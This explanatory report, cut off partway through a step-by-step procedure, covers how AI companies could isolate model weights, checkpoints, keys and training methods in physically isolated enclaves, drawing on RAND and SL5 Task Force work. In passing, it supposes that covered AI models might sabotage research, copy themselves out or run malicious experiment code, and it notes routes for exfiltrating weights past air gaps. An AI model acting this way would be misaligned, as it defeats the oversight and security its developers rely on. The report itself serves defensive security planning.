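# Tiered isolation: keeping only the most sensitive AI weights and research in physically isolated enclaves

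## What tiered isolation is and whom it is meant to stop

Tiered isolation protects an AI company's most valuable secrets from theft. The company keeps a small set of assets, such as a few copies of a trained model or the details of an unpublished training method, in a physically isolated zone (the enclave) and leaves most of its experiments and coding on a research network outside. Few people enter the enclave, and the company tightly limits what data may leave it. The enclave is meant mainly to stop the intelligence services of powerful states, which can combine hacking with bribery, burglary and tampering with equipment.

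A developer also has two simpler options. It can move its whole organization, including its staff, into isolated facilities, or it can rely on access controls, encryption and monitoring without physical isolation. Tiered isolation physically isolates only the most sensitive assets and protects everything else with lighter security. Designs differ on how light that security should be, and in particular on whether the research network may connect to the internet.

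### What there is to steal

The best-studied target is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND, focuses on them because they hold the results of all the expensive work on a model in one file. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy is cheap by comparison, at under half a cent in computing costs per thousand tokens (about 750 words) by RAND's estimate. The thief also needs the model's architecture (its structure before training), but may be able to work that out from the weights. Anyone who holds the weights can also strip out the safety training, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of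 the most capable models of its time had already leaked permanently.

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during or after training. Checkpoints are a security risk because they accumulate. RAND's list of attack routes includes stray copies, such as backups that the security team does not know about, files left over from a training run, or a temporary copy that a researcher meant to delete. An enclave around the main copy does not protect these.

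Companies encrypt stored weights, which makes the cryptographic keys a target too. Many of the experts RAND consulted thought it infeasible to leak a full set of weights through side channels (stray signals such as power draw, radio emissions or sound) because they carry so little data. But a key is small enough to leak this way, and a spy who has it can decrypt a copy of the weights or pose as someone with access to them.

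*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to the report on weights, defines algorithmic insights as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some concern training, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data. Others apply after training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a model on people's judgments of its answers. Still others make a finished model cheaper to run or better at its tasks. Training code contains many of these insights, but they are also found in design documents, chat messages and the memories of the people who did the work.

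Stolen insights are also worth a lot. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that a language model needed to reach a given performance. Stealing weights gives a thief one model that is ready to use, while a stolen training recipe can be applied to every later model if the thief, or a buyer, has enough chips, data and engineers.

### How a SCIF and an air gap work

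The enclave is modeled on the SCIF, or sensitive compartmented information facility. Sensitive compartmented information is intelligence that the US government divides into compartments, each open only to people with specific approval. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, set the basic rules in its 2010 directive *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*. Agencies may process, store, use or discuss such information only inside an accredited SCIF. All SCIFs must meet the same physical and technical requirements unless an agency head grants a waiver.

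A SCIF is a room or building sealed against people, sound and signals. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes thick concrete walls, armed guards, and zones where nobody may bring a phone, USB drive, camera or fitness tracker. Few people have access to more than one working area, so a single disloyal employee sees only part of what the building holds and has trouble carrying it out.

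The computers inside are usually air-gapped, meaning they have no wired or wireless connection to any outside network. Data can enter or leave only on a physical medium that somebody carries, or through a data diode, which is hardware that passes data in one direction only. A remote hacker can therefore no longer probe the machines directly. Isolation also slows down routine work. Administrators have to bring in each software update by hand, and if they fall behind, the machines run old software with known security holes.

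Air gaps also fail more often than the name suggests. The Stuxnet malware reached an Iranian nuclear plant on a thumb drive. The security company ESET, cited by RAND, counted 17 malware frameworks that used USB devices to get into air-gapped networks over 15 years, all with suspected links to states. Many Secret and Top Secret networks run automated tests for accidental links to the internet, and one expert told RAND that unintended communication happened about 300 times a year. An air gap is therefore best understood as a way to limit attackers to a few routes, which guards, searches and hardware then have to cover.

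### The scale, and the attacker at the top of it

How much isolation a company needs depends on who is trying to get in. RAND's 2024 report sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and pairs each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should stop it. After interviewing about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, RAND also drew up a benchmark for each level, a list of measures it considers roughly the minimum. The benchmarks are cumulative, so the last column below lists only measures that each level adds to protect weights, and not all of them.

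| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation | Added protection for weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Access control and logs; encryption on a best-effort basis |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
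| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Access only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Routine operations of leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage; hardware limits on the rate of output |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

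Physical isolation first appears at SL4. For lower levels, RAND's experts thought a company could rely on well-run corporate security and carefully restricted software.

An SL5 attacker has ten times the people of an SL4 attacker and up to a hundred times the money. It also has tools years ahead of anything public, and access to other people's systems that its state has built up over decades. It can use several methods at once, with hackers working on the network while recruiters approach staff and others plant flaws in hardware before the company buys it. The leading cyber powers can mount more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year but only a handful at SL5, so a company faces an SL5 attacker only if it is among some state's few most important targets.

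RAND's wording gets more cautious at the upper levels. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most of the operations it faces, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. The experts disagreed sharply. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against anyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an SL5 attacker. It seems fair to treat the upper levels as informed judgments about what would help, since nobody has tested them as a whole.

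Most of the detailed work on SL5 since then comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025 that brings together security staff from AI companies, data center operators and government specialists. The task force's first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes almost the same attacker as RAND, the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with budgets up to $1 billion. Its main use case is a company close to fully automating AI research, since at that point a stolen model could do the thief's research too. The goal is for companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft also counts AI models as possible insiders that might sabotage research or copy themselves out, although it has no measures specific to that threat yet.

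Not every advanced AI project needs SL5. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, considers it necessary only when a project is so strategic that keeping out top-priority state operations is critical. An early version of an AI Frontiers article misreported him as saying that any "Manhattan Project for AI" would require SL5, and AI Frontiers later corrected it.

Companies have also begun to use the scale in their own policies, somewhat loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes passages in which Google DeepMind recommends level 4 for models that reach its first threshold for automating machine-learning research, and stresses that the whole frontier AI field has to take this on. But the company aligns itself with RAND's security goals, not the specific measures in the benchmarks, so "level 4" in such a policy does not by itself promise isolated storage.

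In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. In May 2025 Thiergart informally estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, writes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that SL5 will probably arrive later than automated AI research unless something changes. The most encouraging recent judgment is in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026), which concludes that companies can already use proven technologies to build facilities that protect models from advanced state attackers. That conclusion covers sites that run finished models, but not training and research, where people keep changing the code.

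### Why most of the staff could stay outside

Few people in AI think that a closed town like Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project housed its scientists and their families, would work again as a way to protect a strategic technology. Thiergart doubted that companies could get all their leading engineers to move to the desert, and thought that compartments as strict as those in most US government programs would reduce productivity too much. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to rural North Dakota would join a startup instead.

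In the same April 2025 article, Nevo replied that SL5 had never meant putting the whole organization in a SCIF. He called that "very, very far from what's actually being suggested", because most of the work in AI labs does not require direct read access to the weights of the full frontier model. He accepted that most people would dislike working under SL5 isolation, but it would apply to small groups working directly on the frontier models.

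The argument rests on the difference between using a model and reading its weights. A researcher testing how a model answers questions can get the answers through an interface, without access to the weights file. Someone running experiments on a small model does not need the large one. In 2024, RAND gave this as one reason why weights are easier to protect than other assets. Its experts disagreed about how many people should have authorized access. Some insisted that no company could secure its weights without cutting that number to something like the low tens, while others called a cut that deep unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

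It is therefore unclear how small Nevo's "small groups" can be. Thiergart and colleagues list the activities that need direct access: training, running the model, fine-tuning it, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings. These make up much of a leading AI company's work. The design saves labor only if most of the people who work on them can prepare their work outside the enclave and send it in.

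The size of frontier weights also helps protect them. They take up terabytes, and moving that much data takes time and leaves traces. Sending one terabyte over a one-megabit-per-second link takes about three months. A one-page description of a training trick crosses the same link in a fraction of a second, and an employee can also memorize it and leak it without using the link.

Insights have no such "size defense", as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it. In one of their examples, the attention mechanism at the heart of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Some insights are less compact, such as a complete training pipeline, which may run to tens of thousands of lines of code and is much harder to steal. Many more people also need to know an insight to do their jobs. Researchers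 improve on it, engineers build it into the code, and executives sometimes see it on a slide. The experts the RAND team consulted named human sources as their top concern, including employees who reveal information by accident.

So Nevo's reassurance applies to weights but not to methods. He co-authored the 2026 report on insights, which rates their protection on a parallel scale, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five attackers. At ISL5, the benchmark bans remote work on the protected insights, restricts travel and includes living quarters on site, somewhat like Los Alamos. Nevo and his co-authors expect security to conflict with productivity more sharply for insights than for weights, because the restrictions apply to people throughout their working day. A developer can choose a different level for each, and might protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks spies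 are more likely to go after the weights.

A company that wants tiered isolation has to decide which people, systems and copies of the weights go inside the boundary, and what may cross it in each direction. It also has to find out how much less the arrangement disrupts ordinary work than moving everyone inside would.

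## Choosing what goes inside, and when

A company has to inventory all its secrets before it can sort them. One training run produces many large files, which engineers copy, shrink and modify for different uses. The methods behind the run are spread across code, logs and people's heads.

### What belongs on the list

The final weights clearly belong in the enclave, and checkpoints are the next candidates. Training a large model takes weeks or months, and the software regularly saves a checkpoint so that a hardware failure does not erase all progress. Checkpoints from the last days of training are almost as capable as the finished model, while very early ones are of little use.

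A full checkpoint also includes the optimizer state, a set of running averages that the training algorithm uses to decide how far to change each weight. Common algorithms keep two such numbers per weight, so the optimizer state takes up about twice as much space as the weights. A thief does not need it to run the model, but it is valuable for continuing the training.

After training ends, the number of copies grows. Teams fine-tune the model, training it a little further for a particular purpose, and each full fine-tuned version is another complete set of weights. Some of these versions are more dangerous than the product. For instance, a safety team may keep one that never learned to refuse harmful requests, to measure what the model could do if misused. Engineers also make compressed copies, which store each weight less precisely. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts the file to a quarter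 of its size, often with only a small loss of ability.

Companies also train smaller, cheaper models on a large model's answers, which is called distillation. The small model belongs on the list, and so do the stored answers, since a thief could use them to train an imitation. Thiergart and colleagues count outputs among the critical assets to protect, along with "covered models", which are frontier models that have passed a capability threshold at which their developers require SL5 protection. They also count inputs, because an attacker who tampers with training data could plant a hidden flaw in the model.

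The training recipe is the combination of code, settings and data choices that produced the model. Experiment logs record what the researchers tried, including failures that a rival without the logs would have to repeat at its own expense. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not match security measures to types of insight, because a recipe often exists in several forms at once and a spy would go after each differently. An inventory should list each form separately, because locking up the code does not protect the recipe if slides describing it remain on a shared drive.

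The last entry is the cryptographic keys, which take up almost no space and unlock every encrypted copy. In the SL5 draft, the AI chips inside the enclave hold their keys in a separate secure component that the host computer cannot read.

### Five tests

A company can sort the list by asking how much harm each item's theft would do, how large the item is, how many people need to read it, whether it reveals anything else, and how soon rivals will have an equivalent.

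The harm from a stolen model depends mostly on what the model can do. RAND leaves models out of its scheme if their weights are not critical to protect, and notes that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once a company has published it. The SL5 draft keeps lower-risk models outside the enclave, where they can carry out experiments that a covered model has planned inside. By the same logic, a company should judge a distilled model by its own abilities, not those of the model it was distilled from.

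Larger weight files are harder to steal because they take longer to transfer out. At one megabit per second, a two-terabyte model takes about six months to transfer. Compressed to a quarter of that size, it takes about six weeks, and a distilled model of 30 gigabytes takes less than three days. The SL5 draft relies on a hardware cap on outbound data, which it acknowledges only works if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. A company with small covered models has to set the cap low enough to protect the smallest one or find another control.

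The burden of isolating something depends largely on how many people need to read it. Machines read the weights all day, but few people need to, and nobody needs to read a key. Researchers and engineers work directly on a training recipe, so moving it into the enclave means moving them in too.

The inventory also has to record what each item reveals. A key gives access to the weights, and logs reveal much of the training recipe. RAND's 2026 report notes that access to weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them, so an old model that is no longer dangerous may still show a thief how the company builds its new ones.

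A company can protect its weights at a higher level than its insights. In RAND's example of level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights, the company would isolate its weight storage and protect its recipes with standard industry practice. The reverse is hard to justify, since a thief could recover some of the well-guarded methods from the poorly guarded weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat insight protection as a layer on top of an appropriate level for the underlying models. The choice also affects construction, because the SCIF building rules that apply in the SL5 draft depend on whether the company is guarding only weights and keys or also its methods.

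Insights are harder to sort than files, because the most valuable ones are not reliably the easiest or the hardest to defend. It helps to ask whether outsiders can detect an insight from the product. Once a company sells a model that visibly reasons before it answers, rivals know that the idea works, although they may not know how to reproduce it. A subtle training trick may leave no trace in the product. The RAND team declines to say which insights deserve protection, since that depends on the company's rivals and on how contested the benefits of secrecy are.

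### Where the copies are

The inventory also needs to list where each copy is kept. RAND considers five environments in which a company has to protect weights, and each tends to produce its own copies.

In the training environment, the weights change constantly and checkpoints pile up. The research environment covers work on trained large models, such as fine-tuning. RAND excludes research on smaller models from it, so most experiments can stay outside an enclave. In internal deployment, the company's own staff use the model, which puts copies on the servers that handle their requests. In public API deployment, customers send requests over the internet, and some also pay to fine-tune the model, which can add a version per customer. In on-premises deployment, another organization runs the model independently, so the developer's inventory includes a copy at that organization's site.

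A stolen copy of a model's weights is worth much the same wherever it came from, but how far the company can isolate a copy depends on where it is used. In its SL5 benchmark, RAND calls for a completely isolated network "except for production use" and says that protecting production models at that level needs more research. The SL5 draft avoids the problem by covering only training, development and internal use, with no publicly accessible systems on the network. A company that sells its best model to the public therefore has copies that this design doesn't cover and needs a separate plan for releasing them.

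### How long a secret stays valuable

Much of the harm from theft disappears once anyone can download the weights of an equally good model. The best evidence on how soon that happens comes from comparing open-weight models with the best closed ones.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the score of each major open-weight model on a common index and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until another open-weight model closes it.

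Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general capability. On cybersecurity tests the gap is six to seven months, according to Barry's Epoch analysis *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which ranks GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai as the best open-weight model. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The gap is probably smaller on public tests because developers can train on the questions, intentionally or not.

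Estimates of the gap range from three to ten months, depending on the measure. For deciding what goes inside the enclave, the most useful estimate is for the capability that makes the model dangerous. If a company worries about hacking, Epoch's estimate of the cyber gap is more useful than a general score.

These figures probably understate how long a model's weights are worth stealing. Raschka measures the lag from when a closed model becomes publicly available, and he notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. An insider could steal the weights months before release. Security may also account for part of the lag. If state-backed rivals could routinely steal frontier weights or methods, open-weight models might trail by less, so a short lag does not show that protection is pointless.

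Still, if a free equivalent arrives within about four months, an enclave for an ordinary commercial model is hard to justify. It would delay a thief by a few months while greatly burdening everyone who works on the model. The case is stronger for a model that can find serious flaws in widely used software, since a thief could do a lot of damage with a few months of exclusive, unsupervised use. It is also stronger if the weights would reveal methods that the company expects to use for several more generations.

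The calculation changes when AI speeds up research. Suppose a leading company's models double its pace of progress, while a rival four months behind continues at the old pace. After a year, the leader has made two years' worth of progress at the old pace and the rival has made one, so the gap has grown to 16 months. A rival that stole the leader's research model at the start could avoid most of that loss, if it had enough chips to run the model at scale. In reality the gap would grow more slowly, because rivals can use AI in their research too. Faster research also makes each model obsolete sooner, so the enclave would guard a quick succession of models. The most important one at any moment would be the one the company is using for research.

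Insights lose value at different rates, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest asking when better methods will replace an insight and when someone else will discover it independently. The eight-month halving time for the computing power that models need can be used to roughly estimate what a secret is worth. A method that halves training costs is worth about eight months of the field's average progress. One that saves ten percent is worth a little over a month, and moving a whole team into an enclave to protect it would probably cost more than the theft. The trend data end in 2023, so these estimates are only a starting point.

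### When to decide

A model's abilities become clear only during and after training, but by then the company has already stored the weights somewhere. The date when the company designates a model as covered therefore determines what it has already exposed.

If the company decides before training starts to isolate a model, it can train the model inside the enclave and save every checkpoint there, so the weights are never outside. But it has to commit without knowing how capable the model will be. The SL5 draft also requires each weight enclave to fit within one facility and prohibits direct network connections between enclaves, which may rule out training across several sites. Even deciding this early does not protect the training recipe, because researchers will have developed much of it in smaller runs on the research network.

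A company can instead test checkpoints during training and move the model inside once it crosses a threshold. The earlier checkpoints will have been stored outside, where they could be stolen. The one saved just before the threshold is nearly as capable, and a thief who also has the optimizer state and enough chips can finish the training. If the company waits until it has evaluated the finished model, the final weights and perhaps several fine-tuned and compressed copies will already have spent weeks outside. Moving the files inside does nothing about a copy that has already been stolen, and the company may not find out for a long time. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced attackers, such as state hacking groups, go undiscovered for years.

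Since a company can release a model from the enclave later but cannot take back a stolen one, it seems best to protect first and evaluate afterwards. RAND mentions this option in passing, suggesting stricter measures by default for potentially risky models that have not yet been assessed. A company might keep every training run above a certain size in the enclave, then move the model to the research network if its test results are unremarkable. The effort wasted on ordinary models depends on how often the company trains at that scale and how well it can predict the results from smaller runs.

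Preparation also takes time. The SL5 Task Force's goal of activating SL5 within six months is realistic only for a company that started on the buildings and hardware years before. Six months is twice Kimi's current lag and about equal to the open-weight gap on cybersecurity, so a company that waits for a finished model to pass the threshold could complete its enclave just as outsiders catch up with that model. Companies therefore have to plan the enclave for the next model, based on a forecast.

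Developers' own safety policies partly determine what goes inside and when. They usually tie security to capability thresholds. Google DeepMind, for example, recommends level 4 security at its threshold for automating machine-learning research. Anthropic has a threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents that the company issued a day apart in November 2026. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model and its tests, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. The next day, the company announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

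Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. A company can use a forecast like this to start building early, but someone still has to designate which models to isolate, because a threshold for the whole company's rate of progress does not identify particular weights.

The triggers also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. It also describes a review before internal deployment, which is earlier than a review before public release but still comes after most checkpoints exist. Whenever a company revises a threshold, it should recheck which models are covered, including older ones.

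Deciding before training can also cause delays. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks to its latest model for safety reasons. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), reported a delay to training, while CyberScoop, in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), reported a delay to release. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the company could extend the delay if its safety and security progress was unsatisfactory by January. The pause concerned safeguards in general, not an enclave, but it suggests how much such a delay could matter, since six weeks is nearly half of the 93 days that separated Kimi from the closed model it had matched.

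### A worked example

Calder is a fictional AI company with 900 employees. It has just trained a two-terabyte flagship model that outperforms every open-weight model and does useful AI research. Calder sorts its assets into three tiers: the enclave; a restricted area of the research network, open only to named people; and the general research network, which has ordinary access controls.

| Asset | Size | People who need to read it | Tier | Main reason |
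| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final flagship weights | 2 TB | 10 | Enclave | Whoever copies them has the whole model |
| Last five checkpoints, with optimizer state | 6 TB each | 10 | Enclave | Nearly as capable, and ready for further training |
| Flagship version that never learned to refuse | 2 TB | 5 | Enclave | The most harmful version to lose |
| Compressed flagship copy | 500 GB | 5 | Enclave | Similar abilities in a quarter of the space |
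| Decryption keys | Under 1 KB | 0 | Enclave, in hardware | They unlock everything above |
| Flagship training recipe | A few MB | 60 | Restricted | Very valuable, but 60 people use it every day |
| Logs of large training runs | 50 GB | 60 | Restricted | They reveal most of the recipe |
| Stored flagship answers | 200 GB | 15 | Restricted | A rival could train an imitation on them |
| Last year's flagship weights | 1 TB | 40 | Restricted | Open-weight models have caught up, but the new flagship still uses its architecture |
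| Small model trained on flagship answers | 30 GB | 200 | General | No better than open-weight models, and built on a published design |
| Small experiments with published methods | 5 TB | 300 | General | Any rival could run them |

The training recipe is the hardest item to place. The harm its theft could cause would justify putting it in the enclave, and its small size makes it easy to steal. Calder leaves it outside because moving it in would mean moving 60 people in too, and because it thinks the most likely thief wants a model that is ready to use. If Calder were more worried about a state with plenty of chips and engineers, it should probably put the recipe inside. It could also compromise by moving in only the two or three steps that rivals would find hardest to rediscover, and the few people who work on them.

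A single criterion is not enough to choose a model's tier. Last year's flagship could go on the general network if all that mattered were how soon rivals will have an equivalent, since they already have one. It stays in the restricted tier because of what its weights reveal. The small model could also move up a tier if tests showed that it had learned an unusual skill, such as writing working exploits, from the flagship's answers.

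Calder will have to choose again what goes inside the enclave, because a new open-weight release might let it move the flagship out, and a new training run will add checkpoints that belong inside.

### The copy that nobody listed

The table covers only what Calder knows about. Suppose that in the week before Calder designated the flagship, an engineer put the compressed copy on a test server in the research network to find out why it ran slowly. The engineer deleted it on Monday, but an automatic backup had saved it over the weekend. The compressed copy is now in the enclave, but a spy could steal the duplicate from a backup server that dozens of administrators can reach.

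RAND lists cases of the same mistake with other kinds of data. A thief stole a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept records on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. Uber kept backups of its user databases in a less secure testing and development environment, where attackers found them. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street. It contained details of security patrols and plans for protecting the Queen.

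Large files can be exposed by accident. In 2023 Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including backups of employees' computers, through an access link that granted wider permissions than intended. That is as much data as 19 copies of Calder's final flagship weights.

RAND's benchmarks require companies to deal with stray copies well before they require physical isolation. At SL2, a company should already control and monitor copies of weights across its whole network and keep them on a limited number of systems, which RAND calls a prerequisite for many other controls. In practice, this means searching storage for large files instead of relying on staff to remember what they copied. The search has to include backups, memory dumps from crashed programs, and old hard drives awaiting disposal.

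Encryption can make a missed copy useless to anyone without the key. In the SL5 design, only the AI chip decrypts the weights, and it encrypts them again before the host computer can read them, so any copy taken from the host would still be encrypted. Thiergart and colleagues find that current commercial chips do not yet fully meet these requirements. Until they do, Calder has to find the backup, delete it, and check the server's logs to see whether anyone has already accessed it.

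## Drawing the boundary between the enclave and the research network

Calder's list specifies what goes inside the enclave but not what surrounds it. The choice of what surrounds it affects many more people, because only 10 of the company's 900 employees need to read the flagship's weights, while hundreds run experiments. Published proposals differ mainly in how much of the company they would physically isolate.

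| Layout | What the company isolates physically | Where most researchers work | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights-only enclave | The systems that hold weights | On an ordinary company network with internet access | Hackers can reach training methods and stored model answers |
| Nested isolation | Those systems, plus the whole research network around them | In SCIF-like rooms without internet access | Work is slower, and attacks can hide in the outside data that researchers need |
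| Everyone inside | All research staff and all data centers | In a SCIF | Recruitment and the pace of research suffer |
| No physical isolation | Nothing | Anywhere | A flaw in the chips or software can expose the weights |

### The case for each layout

An enclave that holds only the weights disrupts daily work the least, because most work on a model does not require reading its weights. For that work, Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* recommends an API vetted by security staff, an interface that accepts requests and returns answers. It reserves air-gapped access for "the most flexible types of access to highly sensitive materials". Everyone else could keep using ordinary laptops and cloud software.

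Redwood Research's 2024 post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* describes a design with three zones. An inner data center holds the weights. Approved researchers who use the model heavily work in an intermediate data center next to it, and an outer one passes answers to customers. The company limits uploads from the inner zones, but staff can still log in remotely and install software packages. A strict enough limit could protect the weights even if hackers controlled the computers inside.

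An upload limit gives much less protection to a training recipe of a few megabytes. Redwood Research also concedes that an intruder could leave the weights in place and use the model without anyone monitoring the answers. Some companies already isolate part of their systems. According to Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, which draws on Financial Times reporting, OpenAI has installed fingerprint scanners and air-gapped systems.

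The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is the most detailed public design. It places one or more "Weight Enclaves" inside a wider "SL5 Network", which is itself air-gapped. The best argument for isolating this outer tier too is that it holds much of what a spy wants. Research code and model answers are among the assets the draft protects, and they are in the outer tier because researchers need them at their desks. The outer air gap also keeps remote hackers from getting a foothold next to the enclave. Nevo told AI Frontiers in 2025 that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract sensitive information from it.

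The SL5 draft requires all of the research network's hardware, including researchers' workstations, to be in Red Zones, which are hardened areas built to SCIF standards. Researchers therefore could not work from home. They also could not join video calls from their desks, because Red Zones can't contain wireless devices, cameras, microphones or video conferencing equipment. The network can include offices in places like San Francisco, so researchers could still work in a city.

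The draft also requires its highest clearance, designed for the custodians of the weights, to enter a Red Zone unescorted. Read literally, this rule means that a researcher who never touches the flagship still needs a custodian's clearance or a permanent escort to work there. Nevo's assurance that SL5 would not put the whole organization in a SCIF may still hold for the sales and legal departments, but it is much less true of researchers. Nested isolation therefore restricts researchers more than a weights-only enclave does.

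Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for moving everyone inside the enclave. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he called for all research staff to work from a SCIF, for air-gapped training and inference (running finished models), and for several people to sign off before any code runs. He thought techniques needed this protection years before weights did, because companies were already working out the techniques behind future models. He estimated that stealing them would be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger.

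Aschenbrenner accepted that security would slow research, but he argued that if every American company slowed by 10 percent (an illustrative figure), the country would still be better off than if rivals stole everything. A company that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors, so he saw this as a collective problem.

Programmers in the Israeli military work for years on air-gapped networks, and they mostly keep the secrets because they understand why secrecy matters. It also helps to isolate staff before a crisis, when a company has time to work out compromises such as a second secure office near where employees live. In a crisis, the company would probably just ban working from home.

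But some of Aschenbrenner's own evidence points toward smaller compartments. He estimated that only dozens of people at a company need the key details of any one breakthrough. He also noted that quantitative trading firms keep secrets that an employee could reveal in an hour's conversation, although he offered this as a model for resisting ordinary economic espionage, not an all-out effort by a state. The spread of AI tools has since made air gaps more burdensome for programmers. An AI company can run its own models inside an air-gapped network, but it would need a separate agreement and installation for every outside product its engineers rely on.

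The last layout relies on access controls and encrypted hardware. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends combining zero trust with confidential computing. Zero trust means the system checks every user, device and program at each request, even inside the company's network. Confidential computing processes data in a protected part of the chip that the operating system and the data center's operator cannot read. Together they address threats that an air gap does little about, such as a disloyal administrator or a stolen password, and researchers can keep their internet access.

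The weakness is that everything depends on the chips. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor in the host computer for memory isolation, and that the manufacturers' security promises exclude physical attacks. A state that could get a person into the building might therefore defeat the chips' protections. Guo and Tomlinson's draft covers only the computing environment, leaving the building and staff to other work, and they note that air-gapping is sometimes necessary. The SL5 draft requires much of the same hardware protection inside its enclaves, so a company that builds this protection first could reuse much of it if it later adds physical isolation.

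The right layout depends largely on what a thief would want from the outer tier. A weights-only enclave seems reasonable for a company that worries mostly about theft of a finished model. Nested isolation makes more sense once AI models do much of the research, because the outer network then holds a stream of new results that a rival could use directly. Moving everyone inside is hard to justify unless the company's methods are its main asset and it cannot confine them to small groups. A layout without physical isolation falls short of RAND's SL4 benchmark, so it suits models whose theft would do limited damage.

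### Where each activity goes in the SL5 draft

The main rule in the SL5 draft is that any system with direct access to a covered model's weights belongs in a Weight Enclave. Training and fine-tuning go inside because they rewrite the weights, and inference goes inside because the chips must load the weights to produce an answer. Researchers elsewhere on the network use the model through an API.

Interpretability work that reads the weights also belongs inside the enclave, and it fits the rules worst. Researchers usually do this work by changing a line of code, looking at the result and changing it again. The draft bans interactive coding environments in the enclave because a person who can run any command next to the weights can copy them. Only software on an approved list may run there.

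A company could approve a general analysis tool once and let researchers choose its settings, such as which layer of the model to examine. That would make the work manageable, but the company would have to limit the settings carefully, because a tool that returns any numbers a researcher requests could be used to export the weights in small pieces.

Most other research runs in the outer tier, where researchers can write quick prototypes and test them on smaller models, using code that has not passed a full human review. Thiergart and colleagues designed this tier largely for automated research, in which a covered model inside the enclave writes an experiment and the code runs outside. Because the code may contain mistakes or be malicious, it runs on physical or virtual machines with limited privileges, cut off as far as possible from the rest of the research network. The results then go back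 into the enclave as text for the model to read.

This split also protects the model from its own experiments. If the code ran next to the weights, a single harmful program could copy or alter them. Outside the enclave, the program can damage only the machine it runs on, provided the confinement holds. If the confinement fails, the program can reach research data but still cannot reach the internet.

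### One code change, from laptop to enclave and back

Suppose Calder has built the design in the SL5 draft, and one of its researchers wants to fine-tune the flagship with a new loss function, the formula that scores a model's mistakes during training. The researcher found the idea in a published paper, along with an open-source software library. The draft specifies the checks but not how companies should organize them, so the details here are one plausible version.

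1. The laptop that downloaded the library can never connect to the research network. The researcher submits the files to a staging area, where software screens them for malicious content. Human reviewers examine anything it flags.
2. To reach a workstation, the researcher leaves their phone behind and enters a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that verifies their identity and admits one person at a time. The workstation has a wired connection to the research network.
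3. The researcher writes the code and tries it on a small model in a confined machine. This step needs no full review, so the researcher can repeat it many times a day.
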